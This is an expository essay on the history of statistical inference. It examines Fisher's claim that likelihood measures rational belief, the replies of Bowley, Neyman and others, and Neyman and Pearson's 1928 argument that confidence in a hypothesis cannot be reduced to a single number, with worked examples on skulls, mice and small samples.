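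In 1925, in a passage that Aldrich quotes, Fisher called likelihood appropriate for "measuring our order of preference among different possible populations". An order of preference ranks the populations but gives no meaning to the size of the gaps between them. Fisher claimed much more in the 1930 paper, where he described likelihood as "just as much as a probability, a numerical measure of rational belief", and said that he had chosen the name for that reason.

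Fisher now had two measures of belief. Probability expresses incomplete knowledge of the sample when the population is known, and likelihood expresses incomplete knowledge of the population when the sample is known. To show why nobody can add likelihoods, he compared the likelihood of "A or B" to "the stature of Jackson or Johnson", which nobody can state without knowing which man is meant. This is awkward for a measure of belief, because a person who believes to some degree that p is 0.8 presumably believes at least as strongly that p is 0.7 or 0.8, and likelihood provides no number for the second belief.

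Fisher (1934), in *Two New Properties of Mathematical Likelihood*, suggested that the whole difficulty over inverse probability might have come from using one concept for reasoning that needs several. In the lecture that December, he said that likelihood "appears to take its place as a measure of rational belief" when people reason from the sample to the population. Fisher (1936), in *Uncertain Inference*, gave a version of this claim that does not mention belief. He said that in problems of estimation, knowledge of the likelihood function, which gives the likelihood of every possible parameter value, takes the place of knowledge of a probability distribution.

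### A population of known form

Fisher made the claim only for what he called problems of estimation, in which the investigator knows the mathematical form of the population and lacks only the values of one or more parameters. In the example of the ten trials, the investigator must know that the trials are independent and that the chance of success is the same in each. If the later patients were sicker than the earlier ones, p⁸(1 − p)² would not be the probability of the data for any value of p, and the investigator could not detect this by comparing the likelihoods of 0.5 and 0.8.

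This also limits what "all the information" can mean in the argument that follows. Suppose the eight successes came first and the two failures last. The order is irrelevant to p under the assumed form, but it is quite relevant to whether the chance of success stayed constant.

Fisher said in the lecture that other logical situations, not yet explored, might need other ways of making uncertain inferences rigorous. Two years later he added that probability and likelihood together might not be enough for every kind of uncertainty. He thought someone might eventually develop a theory for inferring the form of the population from the data, but said none existed.

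Two speakers in the discussion of the lecture thought this restriction was serious. The statistician Leon Isserlis said likelihood applied only in a narrow field where estimates vary from sample to sample in some simple way. Fisher answered that it applies wherever the parameter is well defined, however complicated that variation is. Arthur Bowley, an economist and statistician who opened the discussion, objected that the whole investigation depended on a definite algebraic function for the population. He was right, and Fisher had acknowledged this dependence himself. In practice the form of this function is often another assumption, and any belief that likelihood measures is conditional on it.

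### What makes one estimate better than another

To avoid assuming what he wanted to prove, Fisher proposed to work out what a good estimate is without giving likelihood any special significance, and then see whether likelihood appeared anyway. People want estimates for different purposes, and an estimate can be better for one than for another, so he looked for a requirement that any purpose would impose. He proposed that an estimate should at least be fit to combine with the results of other samples of the same kind to produce a better one.

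Fisher called a method of estimation consistent if its values settle on the parameter it is meant to estimate as the sample grows without limit. This requirement rules out some methods. The proportion of successes is a consistent estimate of p, the probability of success. The square of that proportion is a consistent estimate of p² but not of p, because combining more samples would only bring it closer to p².

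Among consistent estimates, Fisher turned to those that follow a normal distribution in large samples. Their bias tends to zero, so only their variance distinguishes them. This variance is inversely proportional to the sample size, and Fisher called an estimate efficient if its variance is the smallest possible in the limit. In 1922 he had explained efficiency in terms of wasted data. If one estimate has twice the typical error of another, it needs four times as many observations to be equally accurate. Using the less accurate estimate is in effect throwing away three-quarters of the sample, so its efficiency is 25 per cent.

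The 1922 paper also has an example in which averaging the observations does not help. Someone draws lines in random directions through a point at unit distance from a long straight line, and records where each one crosses the long line. The task is to estimate which place on the long line is nearest to the point. The crossings are spread symmetrically around this place, but extreme values are so common that the average of 100 crossings is no more accurate than a single crossing. The median does much better, with a variance of about 2.47/n in large samples of n crossings. The maximum likelihood estimate has a variance of 2/n, so the median is 81 per cent efficient.

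Nothing can improve on 2/n here, and Fisher proved a general result of this kind. Let θ be the parameter and f the probability of a particular kind of observation. He defined the amount of information in one observation as

i = the average of [(1/f) × df/dθ]².

The expression in the brackets is the proportional rate at which the probability of the observation changes as θ changes. If every kind of observation stays equally probable when θ changes, i is zero, and the data have no bearing on θ. In a single trial, the rate is 1/p for a success and −1/(1 − p) for a failure. Squaring these rates and weighting them by their probabilities gives

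i = p × 1/p² + (1 − p) × 1/(1 − p)² = 1/(p(1 − p)).

This is 4 if p is 0.5 and 6.25 if p is 0.8.

The proof turns on what happens when an investigator replaces a sample with an estimate:

1. A whole sample has a rate of the same kind, formed from the probability of the sample. For n independent observations the average of its square is ni.
2. Many different samples lead to the same estimate. The rate for an estimate is the average of the rates for all the samples that lead to it.
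3. Averaging within groups cannot increase the mean square. The mean square of the rate for the estimate is therefore at most ni.
4. If the estimate has a normal distribution around θ with variance V, the mean square of its rate is 1/V.

So 1/V is at most ni, and V is at least 1/(ni). The limit does not depend on how anyone calculates the estimate.

Fisher then looked for a method that reaches the limit. He considered estimates obtained by setting a weighted sum of the observed frequencies equal to zero, and found the weights that minimize the large-sample variance. These weights give the maximum likelihood equation, and the variance is then 1/(ni), provided that i is finite. He had published the method in 1922, admitting that he had no fully rigorous proof of its merits. In the example of ten trials, the observed proportion of successes has variance p(1 − p)/n, which equals 1/(ni) in samples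 of any size. If p is 0.8, the variance is 0.016 and the standard deviation is 0.13.

Bowley questioned how much of this was new. He pointed out that the economist Francis Edgeworth had published the same formula for the variance in 1908 and 1909, and had tried to derive it without inverse probability. Fisher replied that Edgeworth had been too caught up in inverse probability to see that this large-sample result was the key to small samples. Aldrich, citing later research, agrees with Bowley that Edgeworth anticipated a good part of Fisher's 1922 theory.

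### What an estimate leaves out

In small samples, an estimate may not have a normal distribution, so its variance doesn't fully describe its accuracy. Fisher instead applied his definition of information to the estimate's own distribution, which gives the amount of information from the data that the estimate retains. He defended the word "information" by showing that the quantity has properties we would expect from the ordinary meaning of the word. For example, the amounts from independent observations add up, and no estimate contains more information than the data. He also compared information to entropy in thermodynamics. Translating the data into a foreign language or a code loses no information, because the translation is reversible. Calculating an estimate is usually irreversible, and it may lose information but can never create any.

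Sometimes the estimate loses no information. Given eight successes in ten trials, each of the 45 possible orders has a probability of 1/45, whatever p is. The order therefore cannot help to distinguish one value of p from another, and the number of successes contains all the sample's information about p. Fisher called such a statistic sufficient. In 1936 he said that sufficient statistics are exceptional in theory but exist for many of the distributions that statisticians use most.

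The random lines have no sufficient statistic of this kind. If there are only two crossings and they are less than two units apart, the likelihood is highest halfway between them. A pair 0.2 apart and a pair 1.6 apart can therefore give the same estimate. But one unit away from the estimate, the likelihood is 0.26 of its maximum for the close pair and 0.61 for the wide pair. The close pair locates the target more precisely, and an investigator who records only the estimate loses that information.

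The distance between the two crossings indicates how much to trust the estimate, but it does not help to locate the target, since it has the same distribution wherever the target is. Fisher called such a quantity an ancillary statistic. He observed in 1936 that even a sufficient estimate needs one piece of ancillary information, the sample size. Eight successes in 10 trials and 80 in 100 both give an estimate of 0.8, but the larger sample is much stronger evidence against 0.5.

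In all these examples, the missing information is in the shape of the likelihood function around its peak. Fisher drew his conclusion because the maximum likelihood estimate extracts at least as much information as any other estimate, and other features of the curve, such as its second and higher derivatives at the maximum, supply what the estimate leaves out. He had never assumed that likelihood matters for induction, but he found that it conveys "all such information as we possess".

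Fisher admitted that he knew how to use all of this information in only two classes of problem. One has sufficient statistics, and in the other the spacing of the observations is the ancillary information, as with the random lines. He closed the 1936 paper with a puzzle about the remaining problems. An Egyptian village has land of unequal fertility, and the height of the Nile's flood affects each part of it differently. Fisher asked whether the villagers could divide the land so that the households' yields stay in agreed proportions however high the river rises. The height of the flood corresponds to the unknown parameter, and such a division corresponds to an ancillary statistic, whose distribution must be the same for every value of the parameter. He did not know whether a general solution existed.

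Fisher's conclusion about information does not depend on solving this puzzle. Suppose two samples have likelihood functions of the same shape. One sample is then, say, three times as probable as the other for every value of the parameter. Learning which sample occurred cannot favour any value over another, so the likelihood function retains everything in the sample that bears on the parameter.

### From information to belief

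Bowley asked whether likelihood could measure rational belief. He doubted that someone who knew only a point on a curve of error about a population had grounds for any rational belief, "let alone a measurement of it". People need to know the chance that a proportion in the population lies within given limits, and he thought the method supplied only half of this. He also disliked percentages of information. In his view, saying that one variance is 90 per cent of another added nothing to stating the two variances, and treating the smallest variance as the greatest information was arbitrary. Fisher replied that his own real crime must be "introducing ideas", and that Bowley had not shown any of these ideas to be misleading.

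The reply does not address the doubt about belief, which leaves a gap in Fisher's argument. Something can carry all the information without measuring belief. The original record of the ten trials carries all of it, and so does a copy in code, as Fisher noted, but neither is a degree of belief.

The square of the likelihood also carries all the information, since anyone can recover the likelihood from it. On the scale where the highest likelihood is one, p = 0.5 has a likelihood of 0.146 and p = 0.7 has 0.773. Their squares are 0.021 and 0.598. Both scales rank the values of p in the same order and peak at 0.8, and an investigator can combine independent samples by multiplying on either scale. Fisher's argument about information gives no reason to believe in p = 0.5 to the degree 0.146 rather than 0.021.

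Two other considerations do favour the likelihood over its square. Fisher read a likelihood ratio as a ratio of frequencies, which gives it a clear meaning, but only as a statement about samples. Bayes' theorem also multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, not by its square, but Fisher could not rely on the theorem without the prior probabilities he wanted to avoid. At most, then, the argument from estimation supports his wording of 1925, that likelihood gives an order of preference. That support is strongest near the peak of the likelihood in a large sample, where the efficiency of the maximum likelihood estimate is a reason to prefer values close to it.

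Rational belief also depends on what an investigator knows apart from the sample. For the coin from the bag of mostly fair coins, 0.5 still has a relative likelihood of 0.146, but its posterior probability is 0.57, and Fisher accepted Bayes' theorem in such cases. Likelihood could therefore at best measure the belief of someone with no other relevant knowledge, while for everyone else it describes what the sample contributes. Many later defenders of likelihood claimed only that it describes the sample's contribution, which they called evidence.

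The encyclopedia article *Fisher, R. A. (1890–1962)* identifies a further tension. Reasoning from the likelihood function treats results that could have occurred but did not as irrelevant, and Fisher endorsed this in several places. But he recommended likelihood because of how estimates vary over all possible samples, nearly all of which are never drawn. In 1922 he wrote that how far to rely on an estimate of p must depend on how the number of successes varies between samples from the same population. Choosing a method for its average performance is consistent with then judging each case by the data in hand, but good average performance does not show that 0.146 is the right degree of belief after one particular set of ten trials.

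Abraham Wolf, a logician who spoke later in the discussion, was more sympathetic to Fisher. He had argued for nearly 25 years that induction does not rest on probability, and he was glad that Fisher agreed. But he wanted to know whether the proposed measures of reliability were subjective or objective, and how they would be used in science. He said that when he tried to treat fractions of probability as measures of what his belief ought to be, he "found it impossible to adjust his belief" to them. He thought the scientific value lay in the frequencies.

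Wolf was speaking about probability, but his difficulty applies at least as much to likelihood. A person can use a probability of 0.13 to decide what odds to accept in a bet, but cannot use a relative likelihood of 0.146 that way without combining it with a prior. In his reply, Fisher restated his frequency definition of probability. He added that any cogent induction must be capable of a rigorous mathematical justification, and that likelihood made this possible in problems of estimation. He did not explain how a person should adjust a belief to a likelihood.

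Fisher did not use likelihoods in either of the lecture's examples to say how strongly anyone should believe the competing hypotheses. In one, he analysed records of criminals with a twin of the same sex. Ten of the 13 identical twins also had convictions, compared with two of the 17 non-identical twins. He calculated that if the causes of conviction were the same in both groups, a disproportion this large would arise about once in 2,150 trials. This is a test of significance based on a tail area. The other example, on estimating the density of bacteria, dealt mainly with fiducial limits.

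### Neyman's two questions

In written comments, Neyman praised Fisher for starting a period of criticism and reconstruction in statistics, but said that his own psychology led him to wonder whether he could "do differently". He then asked two questions about the claim that likelihood measures rational belief.

Neyman began by asking whether likelihood provides a new basis for reasoning from sample to population, independent of the theory of probability. He pointed out that the standard deviation is essential to many statistical problems, but nobody regards it as such a basis. It matters because of properties that people prove within probability theory. Neyman thought that likelihood had the same standing, and compared it to geodesic lines, the shortest paths on a surface, such as great-circle routes on a globe. Geodesics are an important concept, and geometers define them and prove their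 properties within geometry.

In support, Neyman listed results that Fisher had proved. No estimate has a large-sample variance below 1/(ni), and the maximum likelihood estimate reaches that limit. Neyman added that if a sufficient estimate exists, it is a maximum likelihood estimate, and Fisher replied that he had proved this in his first major paper on the subject. All these results are theorems of probability. Neyman wrote that statisticians use maximum likelihood because of these theorems, and "not because we believe blindly in some magic properties of this function".

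Neyman also asked whether statisticians could do without likelihood, even if it were independent, by constructing a theory that rested solely on probability and was adequate for practical work. Such a theory would need its own principle for choosing between methods. Fisher's principle was the amount of information, which Neyman considered "too complicated and too remote" for the purpose. He suspected that people followed it partly because nobody likes to hear that they are losing information. He thought they might be less willing to follow it if someone put the phrase into ordinary language and they realised that a result about large samples may fail in small ones. Pearson also doubted that Fisher's definition of information was as important as Fisher believed.

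Neyman proposed the frequency of errors in judgment as an alternative principle. Anyone who answers a statistical question wants to avoid being wrong, so if method A gives wrong answers less often than method B, nobody will choose B unless A is too difficult to apply. He called this so simple and persuasive that he could not imagine a psychology that would reject it. Statisticians could then look for the methods of estimating parameters and testing hypotheses that minimize the probability of error, using only the classical theory of probability.

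The principle is easier to explain than the amount of information, but it concerns how often a method leads to errors when used repeatedly. Fisher wanted to know what one sample justifies believing about one population. Neyman's theory included no measure of rational belief to replace likelihood.

In practice the two theories often agreed. In a problem about the density of bacteria, Neyman had recently found that the amount of information was closely related to the width of his confidence intervals, although he could show the connection only numerically.

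In his reply, Fisher said he had meant to show that all the valuable properties of likelihood can be proved without first assuming that it has any value. It seemed to follow, he conceded, that likelihood "could be eliminated completely from discussions of estimation", although they might become more cumbersome. But he said a similar argument could eliminate temperature from physics. Likelihood had been an aid to thought, and he believed statisticians should use it for what it was worth until they found something better. He also corrected Neyman, saying that he had developed the amount of information as a separate concept precisely for small samples with skewed distributions, where its advantages would be clearest.

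The comparison with temperature fairly answers the question of whether statistics could do without likelihood, since a concept can be dispensable in principle and still be the best one available. The comparison gives less support to the claim that likelihood measures belief. People could tell hot things from cold ones before they had thermometers, so they could check that a thermometer agreed with them. Fisher had no independent way to check whether a likelihood agreed with a rational person's degree of belief, and his theorems are about the accuracy of estimates rather than belief.

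Fisher and Neyman were each partly right about whether likelihood is independent of probability. Every likelihood is proportional to a probability of the data, and the proofs of its properties use only probability theory, as Neyman said. Fisher's claim was about how to express uncertainty about a hypothesis after observing the data. He counted it as "one solid step gained" that in some situations likelihood can express this uncertainty when probability cannot. Neyman's comparison with geodesics doesn't refute that, because a quantity defined using probabilities can still have a use that no probability has.

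### Grading values by their likelihood

For many years Fisher did little to turn likelihood into a practical way of stating conclusions. Aldrich notes that he developed no such methods in the 1920s, despite his declarations about rational belief, and that in 1922 he recommended maximum likelihood mainly for its performance in repeated samples. Fisher returned to the question in his 1956 book, *Statistical Methods and Scientific Inference*, where he graded the possible values of a parameter by their likelihood relative to the maximum, with dividing lines at one-half, one-fifth and one-fifteenth. He described values outside such limits as "implausible", and those below one-fifteenth as "obviously open to grave suspicion".

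The ranges for the ten trials end where p⁸(1 − p)² falls to each fraction of its value at p = 0.8. The last column shows the effect of a larger sample with the same proportion of successes.

| Likelihood relative to the maximum | Values of p, 8 successes in 10 | Values of p, 80 successes in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1/2 | 0.63 to 0.92 | 0.75 to 0.84 |
| At least 1/5 | 0.53 to 0.96 | 0.72 to 0.86 |
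| At least 1/15 | 0.44 to 0.98 | 0.70 to 0.88 |

The value p = 0.5 has a relative likelihood of 0.146, so it is outside the one-fifth range but inside the one-fifteenth range. On Fisher's grading, it is rather implausible after ten trials but not yet open to grave suspicion. After 80 successes in 100 trials, it is far outside every range. The method thus gives the precision of the estimate as well as its value, and it uses the whole curve, as Fisher recommended in his argument about information.

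The ranges, like the likelihoods, do not depend on the choice of scale. Expressed as odds of success, the one-fifth range for the ten trials runs from 1.1 to 22, which are the odds corresponding to probabilities of 0.53 and 0.96.

But the three fractions are conventions that Fisher's theorems do not single out. The table also does not give the probability that p lies in any of the ranges. The figure of 0.146 is easy to misread as a posterior probability, because it is close to 0.13, the posterior probability that p is 0.5 when 0.5 and 0.8 are the only possible values and start out equally probable. In that case 0.146 is the posterior odds on 0.5 against 0.8, which correspond to a probability of 0.13. With any other priors, the posterior probability may be far from 0.146.

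When samples are large, the true value of the parameter falls outside the one-half range in about 24 per cent of them, outside the one-fifth range in about 7 per cent, and outside the one-fifteenth range in about 2 per cent. Someone who followed Neyman's principle could use the ranges for these error rates alone, without accepting that likelihood measures belief.

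## Why Neyman and Pearson refused to reduce confidence to one number

In his comments on Fisher's lecture, Neyman said statisticians could do without likelihood. But he and Pearson had built their first theory of tests on it in 1928. In two papers that year, they used likelihood as a guide to how much confidence a hypothesis deserves, but they denied that likelihood, or any other single number, could measure that confidence.

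### "Probability" in a very wide sense

Neyman and Pearson began with an investigator who must decide whether a sample came at random from a particular population. They called the claim that it did Hypothesis A. They represented every possible sample of n observations as a point in n-dimensional space, and a test as a system of contours, or boundaries, in that space. Each contour might contain all samples with the same mean, for example, or in a different system, all samples with the same standard deviation. The investigator chooses a system in which Hypothesis A becomes "less and less probable" as the sample point moves outwards.

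In a footnote, Neyman and Pearson asked readers to take the word "probability" here in a very wide sense, not necessarily as "a single numerical measure of inverse probability". They meant that the investigator's confidence in the hypothesis falls as the sample crosses the contours, for a reason that depends on which contours the investigator is using. For example, confidence may fall because the sample's mean is far from the predicted one or because its spread is too wide.

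Neyman and Pearson opened the second part of the work more bluntly, calling it "of course impossible in practice" to scale confidence "with any single numerical criterion". In the next sentence they added that some numerical measure was still "essential as a guide and control". They objected on practical grounds to relying on one number alone, contrasting an ideal situation with the real one. They did not argue that confidence is, by its nature, impossible to express as a number.

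### Knowledge without a number

Neyman and Pearson refused mainly because investigators usually know something relevant before they see the sample, but can rarely say exactly how much it should count. For example, someone testing a hypothesis about a mean often has a rough idea of the population's standard deviation, σ. Neyman and Pearson said such a person may be able to name broad limits that σ must lie within, and narrower but vaguer limits that it probably lies within.

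Neyman and Pearson thought that the investigator would find it hard, on reflection, to justify a prior that makes all values of σ between the limits equally probable, rather than all values of σ². Fisher made the same objection to uniform priors, but his complaint was about people who knew nothing and pretended to know a distribution. Neyman and Pearson concluded instead that any exact distribution would misstate what their investigator does know.

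Neyman and Pearson used ten skulls to show how much such vague knowledge can matter. The cephalic index is the breadth of a skull as a percentage of its length. Measurements of 884 ancient Egyptian skulls had a mean index of 75.06 and a standard deviation of 2.68, while the ten skulls had a mean of 73.47 and a standard deviation of 5.94. The hypothesis is that the ten came from a population with the Egyptian mean. The table gives the proportion of random samples that would fit the hypothesis no better than these ten do.

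| What the investigator knows about σ | Test | Proportion of samples |
|---|---|---|
| It is 2.68 | Likelihood ratio | Below 0.0001 |
| It is between 2.5 and 4.0 | Likelihood ratio, taking σ as 4.0 | Below 0.08 |
| Nothing | Student's test | 0.44 |
| Nothing | Likelihood ratio, taking the best-fitting σ, 6.15 | About 0.7 |

Student's test compares the error in the sample mean with the spread of the sample, so it needs no value for σ. Here it gave no reason to doubt the hypothesis. But the standard deviations of five collections of skulls ranged from 2.68 to 3.88, which suggested that σ for a single race lies between 2.5 and 4.0. Even with σ at 4.0, the value in this range most favourable to the hypothesis, fewer than 8 per cent of samples would differ from the hypothesis as much as this one did if it were true. Neyman and Pearson concluded that the hypothesis was far less likely than Student's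 test suggested.

Most of this disagreement comes from the spread of the ten values. If σ is 4.0, a sample mean at least this far from 75.06 would occur about 21 per cent of the time. The evidence is therefore stronger against the ten skulls coming from a single race than against the Egyptian mean. The investigator's knowledge of other skulls is clearly relevant to the conclusion, but it is much too imprecise to serve as a prior distribution for σ.

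### A sample close to the centre

Confidence in a hypothesis also depends on what else could explain the data. Neyman and Pearson argued that an investigator should not reject a hypothesis merely because it makes the sample very rare, if they can conceive of no more probable one. Pearson later credited the idea of considering alternatives to a May 1926 letter from William Gosset, the statistician who published as "Student".

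Their example for this point was a sample of eight values:

+1.0, +0.4, −0.6, +0.1, −1.1, −0.3, −0.1, +0.2.

The hypothesis is that the eight values come from a normal population with mean 0 and standard deviation 100. All eight are very close to 0, where the normal curve is highest, so the sample's probability density under the hypothesis is almost as high as possible. An investigator who judged samples only by their density would find nothing wrong, since almost every other sample from this population would have a lower density.

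But Neyman and Pearson said that an investigator who saw these values "would instinctively reject" the hypothesis that the standard deviation was 100, unless there were very strong prior grounds for it, because a standard deviation of about 0.5 is far more plausible. They then used likelihood to express this judgment in numbers.

The peak of a normal curve is inversely proportional to its standard deviation, so the curve for 0.5 is 200 times as high at the centre as the curve for 100. With eight independent observations this factor enters eight times, and 200⁸ is about 2.6 × 10¹⁸. But the narrower curve also falls away much faster on either side of 0, and the distances of the eight values from 0 reduce the advantage by a factor of e^5.76, or 317. The two densities are

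6.4 × 10⁻²⁰ for a standard deviation of 100, and 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ for 0.5.

Although the sample is at the centre of what the hypothesis of 100 predicts, that hypothesis has only 1.24 × 10⁻¹⁶ times the likelihood of its rival.

Eight values from such a population would hardly ever be so close together. The investigator still has to think about alternatives before rejecting the hypothesis, because a test based on the sample's standard deviation would detect this closeness but other tests would not. The following figures come from applying four tests to the same eight values and hypothesis.

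| Feature of the sample | Probability, under the hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme |
|---|---|
| Total distance of the values from 0 | Almost exactly 1 |
| Mean, in either direction | 0.999 |
| Standard deviation, this small or smaller | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Likelihood compared with the best-fitting normal population | About 10⁻¹⁴ |

Every sample is extreme in some respect, so, as Neyman and Pearson pointed out, someone could always construct a test of any desired severity that the sample would fail. The investigator therefore needs a reason to test one feature rather than another. Here the small spread matters because a population with a smaller standard deviation would explain it.

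Neyman and Pearson also wanted a criterion that did not depend on how the investigator described the sample. One of the tests they considered ranks samples by the joint density of their mean and standard deviation. Replacing the standard deviation with its square changes the ranking, although both descriptions contain the same information. The ratio of two likelihoods does not change when the investigator relabels the observations, and they called this invariance "a point of considerable importance".

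### Two values and an unstable alternative

In the next example, the investigator has only two observations, +0.4 and −0.6, and the same two hypotheses. The curve for a standard deviation of 0.5 is 200 times as high at its centre as the curve for 100, which gives a factor of 200², or 40,000, for two observations. The distances of the two values from 0 reduce this by a factor of 2.8, so a standard deviation of 0.5 still has about 14,000 times the likelihood of one of 100.

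Neyman and Pearson nevertheless said that they would not reject the hypothesis of 100 on this evidence if they had some prior grounds for it. They would be quite ready to find that a third observation was +50 or −100. The alternative was not yet what they called "a stable alternative". A third value of +50 would be 100 standard deviations from the mean of the alternative population and would rule that population out at once.

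Neyman and Pearson did not define stability, but part of the problem is that investigators often choose the alternative after seeing the data. If any normal population may serve as a rival, two values that happen to be close will always suggest one with a tiny standard deviation. Two random values from a population with a standard deviation of 100 fall within one unit of each other about once in 180 pairs. Every time this happens, some other normal population has more than 14,000 times the likelihood of the true one. With eight values, a spread as small as the one in the example would occur by chance only about three times in 10¹⁵ samples, so the risk of this kind of mistake is negligible.

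This explanation is incomplete, because both values are also close to 0, the mean under the original hypothesis. If the investigator had named the standard deviation of 0.5 in advance, with the same mean, the ratio of 14,000 would be strong evidence. Anyone who still expected a third value of +50 would have to begin with a very strong belief in the larger standard deviation. Neyman and Pearson allowed for such a belief without saying how strong it would have to be, and their verdict on the two values combines this prior judgment with a warning about small samples.

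### Different tests, different figures

In the skull example, an investigator who knew nothing about σ could get 0.44 from Student's test, or about 0.7 by picking the σ that best suits the hypothesis and asking how surprising the sample would be even then. Neyman and Pearson called the second approach perhaps the more cautious attitude, since anyone who rejects the hypothesis with that σ would reject it with every other σ as well. They thought it impossible to claim that one approach was correct and the other wrong, and said the two scales correspond to a "difference in attitude of mind".

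A person who rejects hypotheses whenever any test gives a figure below 0.01 will reach different conclusions depending on which test they use. Neyman and Pearson used the word "thoughtlessly" for this habit, and their remedy was to understand what each figure meant.

The choice of test often made little practical difference. Neyman and Pearson imagined 30 workers doing a job by one method in an average of 53.7 seconds, and 40 workers doing it by another in an average of 55.2 seconds. Comparing the difference with its standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) gives a probability of about 0.002 for a difference at least this large in either direction if the methods were equally quick. Fisher's version of Student's test, which assumes that the two groups have the same standard deviation, gives 0.004. For a third test, they found the single normal population that best fitted both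 groups, tested each group against it, and multiplied the two results to get 0.016. The three figures differ by a factor of eight, but Neyman and Pearson concluded that the first method was almost certainly quicker whichever figure they used.

Neyman and Pearson did not regard this variety as a defect that a better theory would remove, and wrote in their conclusion that "each individual must reason out for himself his own philosophy". But this variety is a weaker argument against a single measure than the argument from prior knowledge. If two tests use different features of the data, or make different assumptions about σ, their results may differ simply because the questions differ. That shows a tail area is not a measure of confidence, but leaves open whether some other quantity might be.

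### No final verdict

Neyman and Pearson also insisted that a test gives "no final verdict" and only helps the people who use it to reach their own decision. They applied the likelihood-ratio test to another ten skulls, which came from Farringdon Street in London, as they disclosed in a footnote. The skulls had a mean index of 75.51 and a standard deviation of 2.06, and about half of all random samples from the Egyptian population would fit that population less well. They wrote that, judged by this index alone, there was no reason to doubt that the skulls were Egyptian.

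The test had worked correctly, since the London skulls did have ordinary values for an Egyptian sample. An investigator who knew where they were dug up would ignore the figure of one-half.

They also gave an example of a small probability that could mislead. Male mice in a large population weighed 23.8 grams on average, with a standard deviation of 3.1. Four mice weighed 21.0, 21.0, 20.0 and 20.5 grams, and only about 0.2 per cent of random samples would have disagreed so much with the population figures. The probability was this small mainly because the four weights were so similar. The mice did belong to the population, but they were litter-mates, which resemble one another, so they were not a random sample.

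An investigator who had considered only other normal populations would have concluded that these mice came from one with a smaller standard deviation. Neyman and Pearson advised against discarding a hypothesis until the investigator has examined the suggested alternative and ruled out explanations such as errors of measurement or recording. In a sample of five, a single faulty observation may change the result. Calculations from the likelihoods of normal populations cannot include these possibilities, because each likelihood is calculated on the assumption that the sample is random and the records are accurate.

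### Adding up likelihoods

In the same paper, Neyman and Pearson worked through the problem from the other direction, starting from the sample and asking about the population. They said that some people might think this "the more logical of the two" approaches. Each normal population is now a point on a plane, with its mean a on one axis and its standard deviation σ on the other. For a sample of n values with mean M and standard deviation s, the likelihood of a population is proportional to

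σ⁻ⁿ × exp(−n[(M − a)² + s²] / 2σ²).

The ordinary inverse method would multiply the likelihood by a prior for a and σ. Neyman and Pearson considered it almost impossible to state such a prior exactly, so they used the likelihood alone, which they acknowledged was equivalent to using a constant prior. A published abstract of their paper is harsher about that assumption, calling it arbitrary and results based on it "of doubtful value".

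Raw likelihoods are awkward to interpret because they are usually tiny, like the 6.4 × 10⁻²⁰ in the sample of eight. They put them on a more familiar scale in four steps:

1. Draw the curve through all the populations that have the same likelihood as the one in question. It surrounds the best-fitting population, for which a = M and σ = s.
2. Integrate the likelihood over the whole plane, and call the total I.
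3. Integrate it over the part of the plane outside the curve, and call this I′.
4. Divide I′ by I.

The result is 1 for the best-fitting population and approaches 0 as the likelihood falls. It has the form of a posterior probability, given a constant prior, that the true population has a lower likelihood than the one in question.

The answers were almost the same as those of the direct method, which starts from the population. For a hypothesis about the mean alone, let z = (M − a)/s. In the direct method, z has a distribution proportional to

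(1 + z²)^(−n/2),

which is the basis of Student's test. The inverse method gives

(1 + z²)^(−(n − 1)/2).

The only change is that n − 1 replaces n. The same difference appeared when they tested the mean and standard deviation together, and again for rectangular populations, in which all values within a fixed range are equally common. One of them first found two of the direct results for rectangular populations by solving the inverse problem and, relying on this pattern, changing n − 1 to n.

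For the ten skulls with a mean of 73.47, the direct method gives a probability of 0.221 for a deviation at least this large in one direction. The inverse formula gives 0.235, although Neyman and Pearson printed 0.223. The two methods can differ more in very small samples. If three observations have a mean two sample standard deviations above the hypothetical value, the direct method gives 0.053 and the inverse formula gives 0.148. Neyman and Pearson said people would draw conclusions from such samples with some hesitation anyway.

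Fisher had ruled out this procedure in 1922, when he wrote that likelihood cannot be integrated. Neyman and Pearson cited the passage and agreed with it "in the strict sense", but said they were using I′/I only as a transformation of the likelihood. For any one sample, the ratio ranks all the populations in the same order as the likelihood does, but gives them more convenient numbers.

This answer gets the order right, but its numbers change if σ² or the logarithm of σ replaces σ on the axis, because the area under any likelihood curve depends on the choice of scale. Neyman and Pearson had said that an investigator could not justify an even spread over σ rather than σ², and they had praised the likelihood ratio for not depending on such choices, an advantage their integrated likelihood lacked.

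The choice of scale also explains why the formula contains n − 1 instead of n. For the ten skulls, a constant prior for σ gives 0.235 and a constant prior for σ² gives 0.251. A constant prior for the logarithm of σ gives exactly 0.221, the same as Student's test, and the formula then contains n. So their two methods differed because they measured the spread by σ, and not every argument from the sample to the population would produce that difference. For a sample of two, integrating over a and σ makes the total I infinite, so the ratio does not exist.

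Their defence is weaker still when the hypothesis is about the mean alone. To measure the probability that the mean lies between two limits, they integrated the likelihood over a strip of the plane containing every value of σ. The result is no longer a transformation of one population's likelihood, because the strip contains infinitely many populations. They conceded that one could not speak of the likelihood of such a group, only of its posterior probability under a constant prior. They said the integral would still provide "some form of measure", whatever its "exact interpretation", but the interpretation was what mattered to Fisher.

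### A Bayesian with imprecise priors

Their refusal counts strongly against using Bayes' theorem mechanically, by putting in a uniform prior and reading off how confident to be. The result would look exact, but it would leave out what the investigator knew about other skulls, or about where the mice came from. Statisticians in the 1920s mostly had this kind of inverse probability in mind. Erich Lehmann, a statistician who worked with Neyman at Berkeley, later wrote a history of the period. A *Book Review* of it quotes his distinction between Laplace's approach, in which a prior represents complete ignorance, and the subjective approach that Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s. In the subjective approach, a prior expresses a particular person's degrees of belief.

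A Bayesian of either kind can also apply Bayes' theorem to every prior that fits what they know, rather than choosing one, and report the range of results. A Bayesian who does this accepts most of what Neyman and Pearson said about prior knowledge, including their remark that investigators can often name limits even when they cannot name a distribution.

The method even reproduces their judgments about the two small samples. Suppose the investigator considers only two possible standard deviations, 100 and 0.5, and has good reason to expect 100, but can say only that the prior odds in its favour are between a thousand to one and a million to one.

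| Sample | Likelihood of 100 relative to 0.5 | Posterior probability of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Two values | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | Between 0.07 and 0.99 |
| Eight values | 1.24 × 10⁻¹⁶ | At most about 10⁻¹⁰ |

After two values, the investigator's knowledge does not settle the matter, and it would be reasonable to wait for a third. After eight, the vagueness of the prior no longer matters. An investigator who cannot state an exact prior can therefore still use posterior probabilities, but should not report a single one when different reasonable priors lead to different conclusions. In a later paper, Neyman and Pearson looked for statements that would hold whatever the prior probabilities were.

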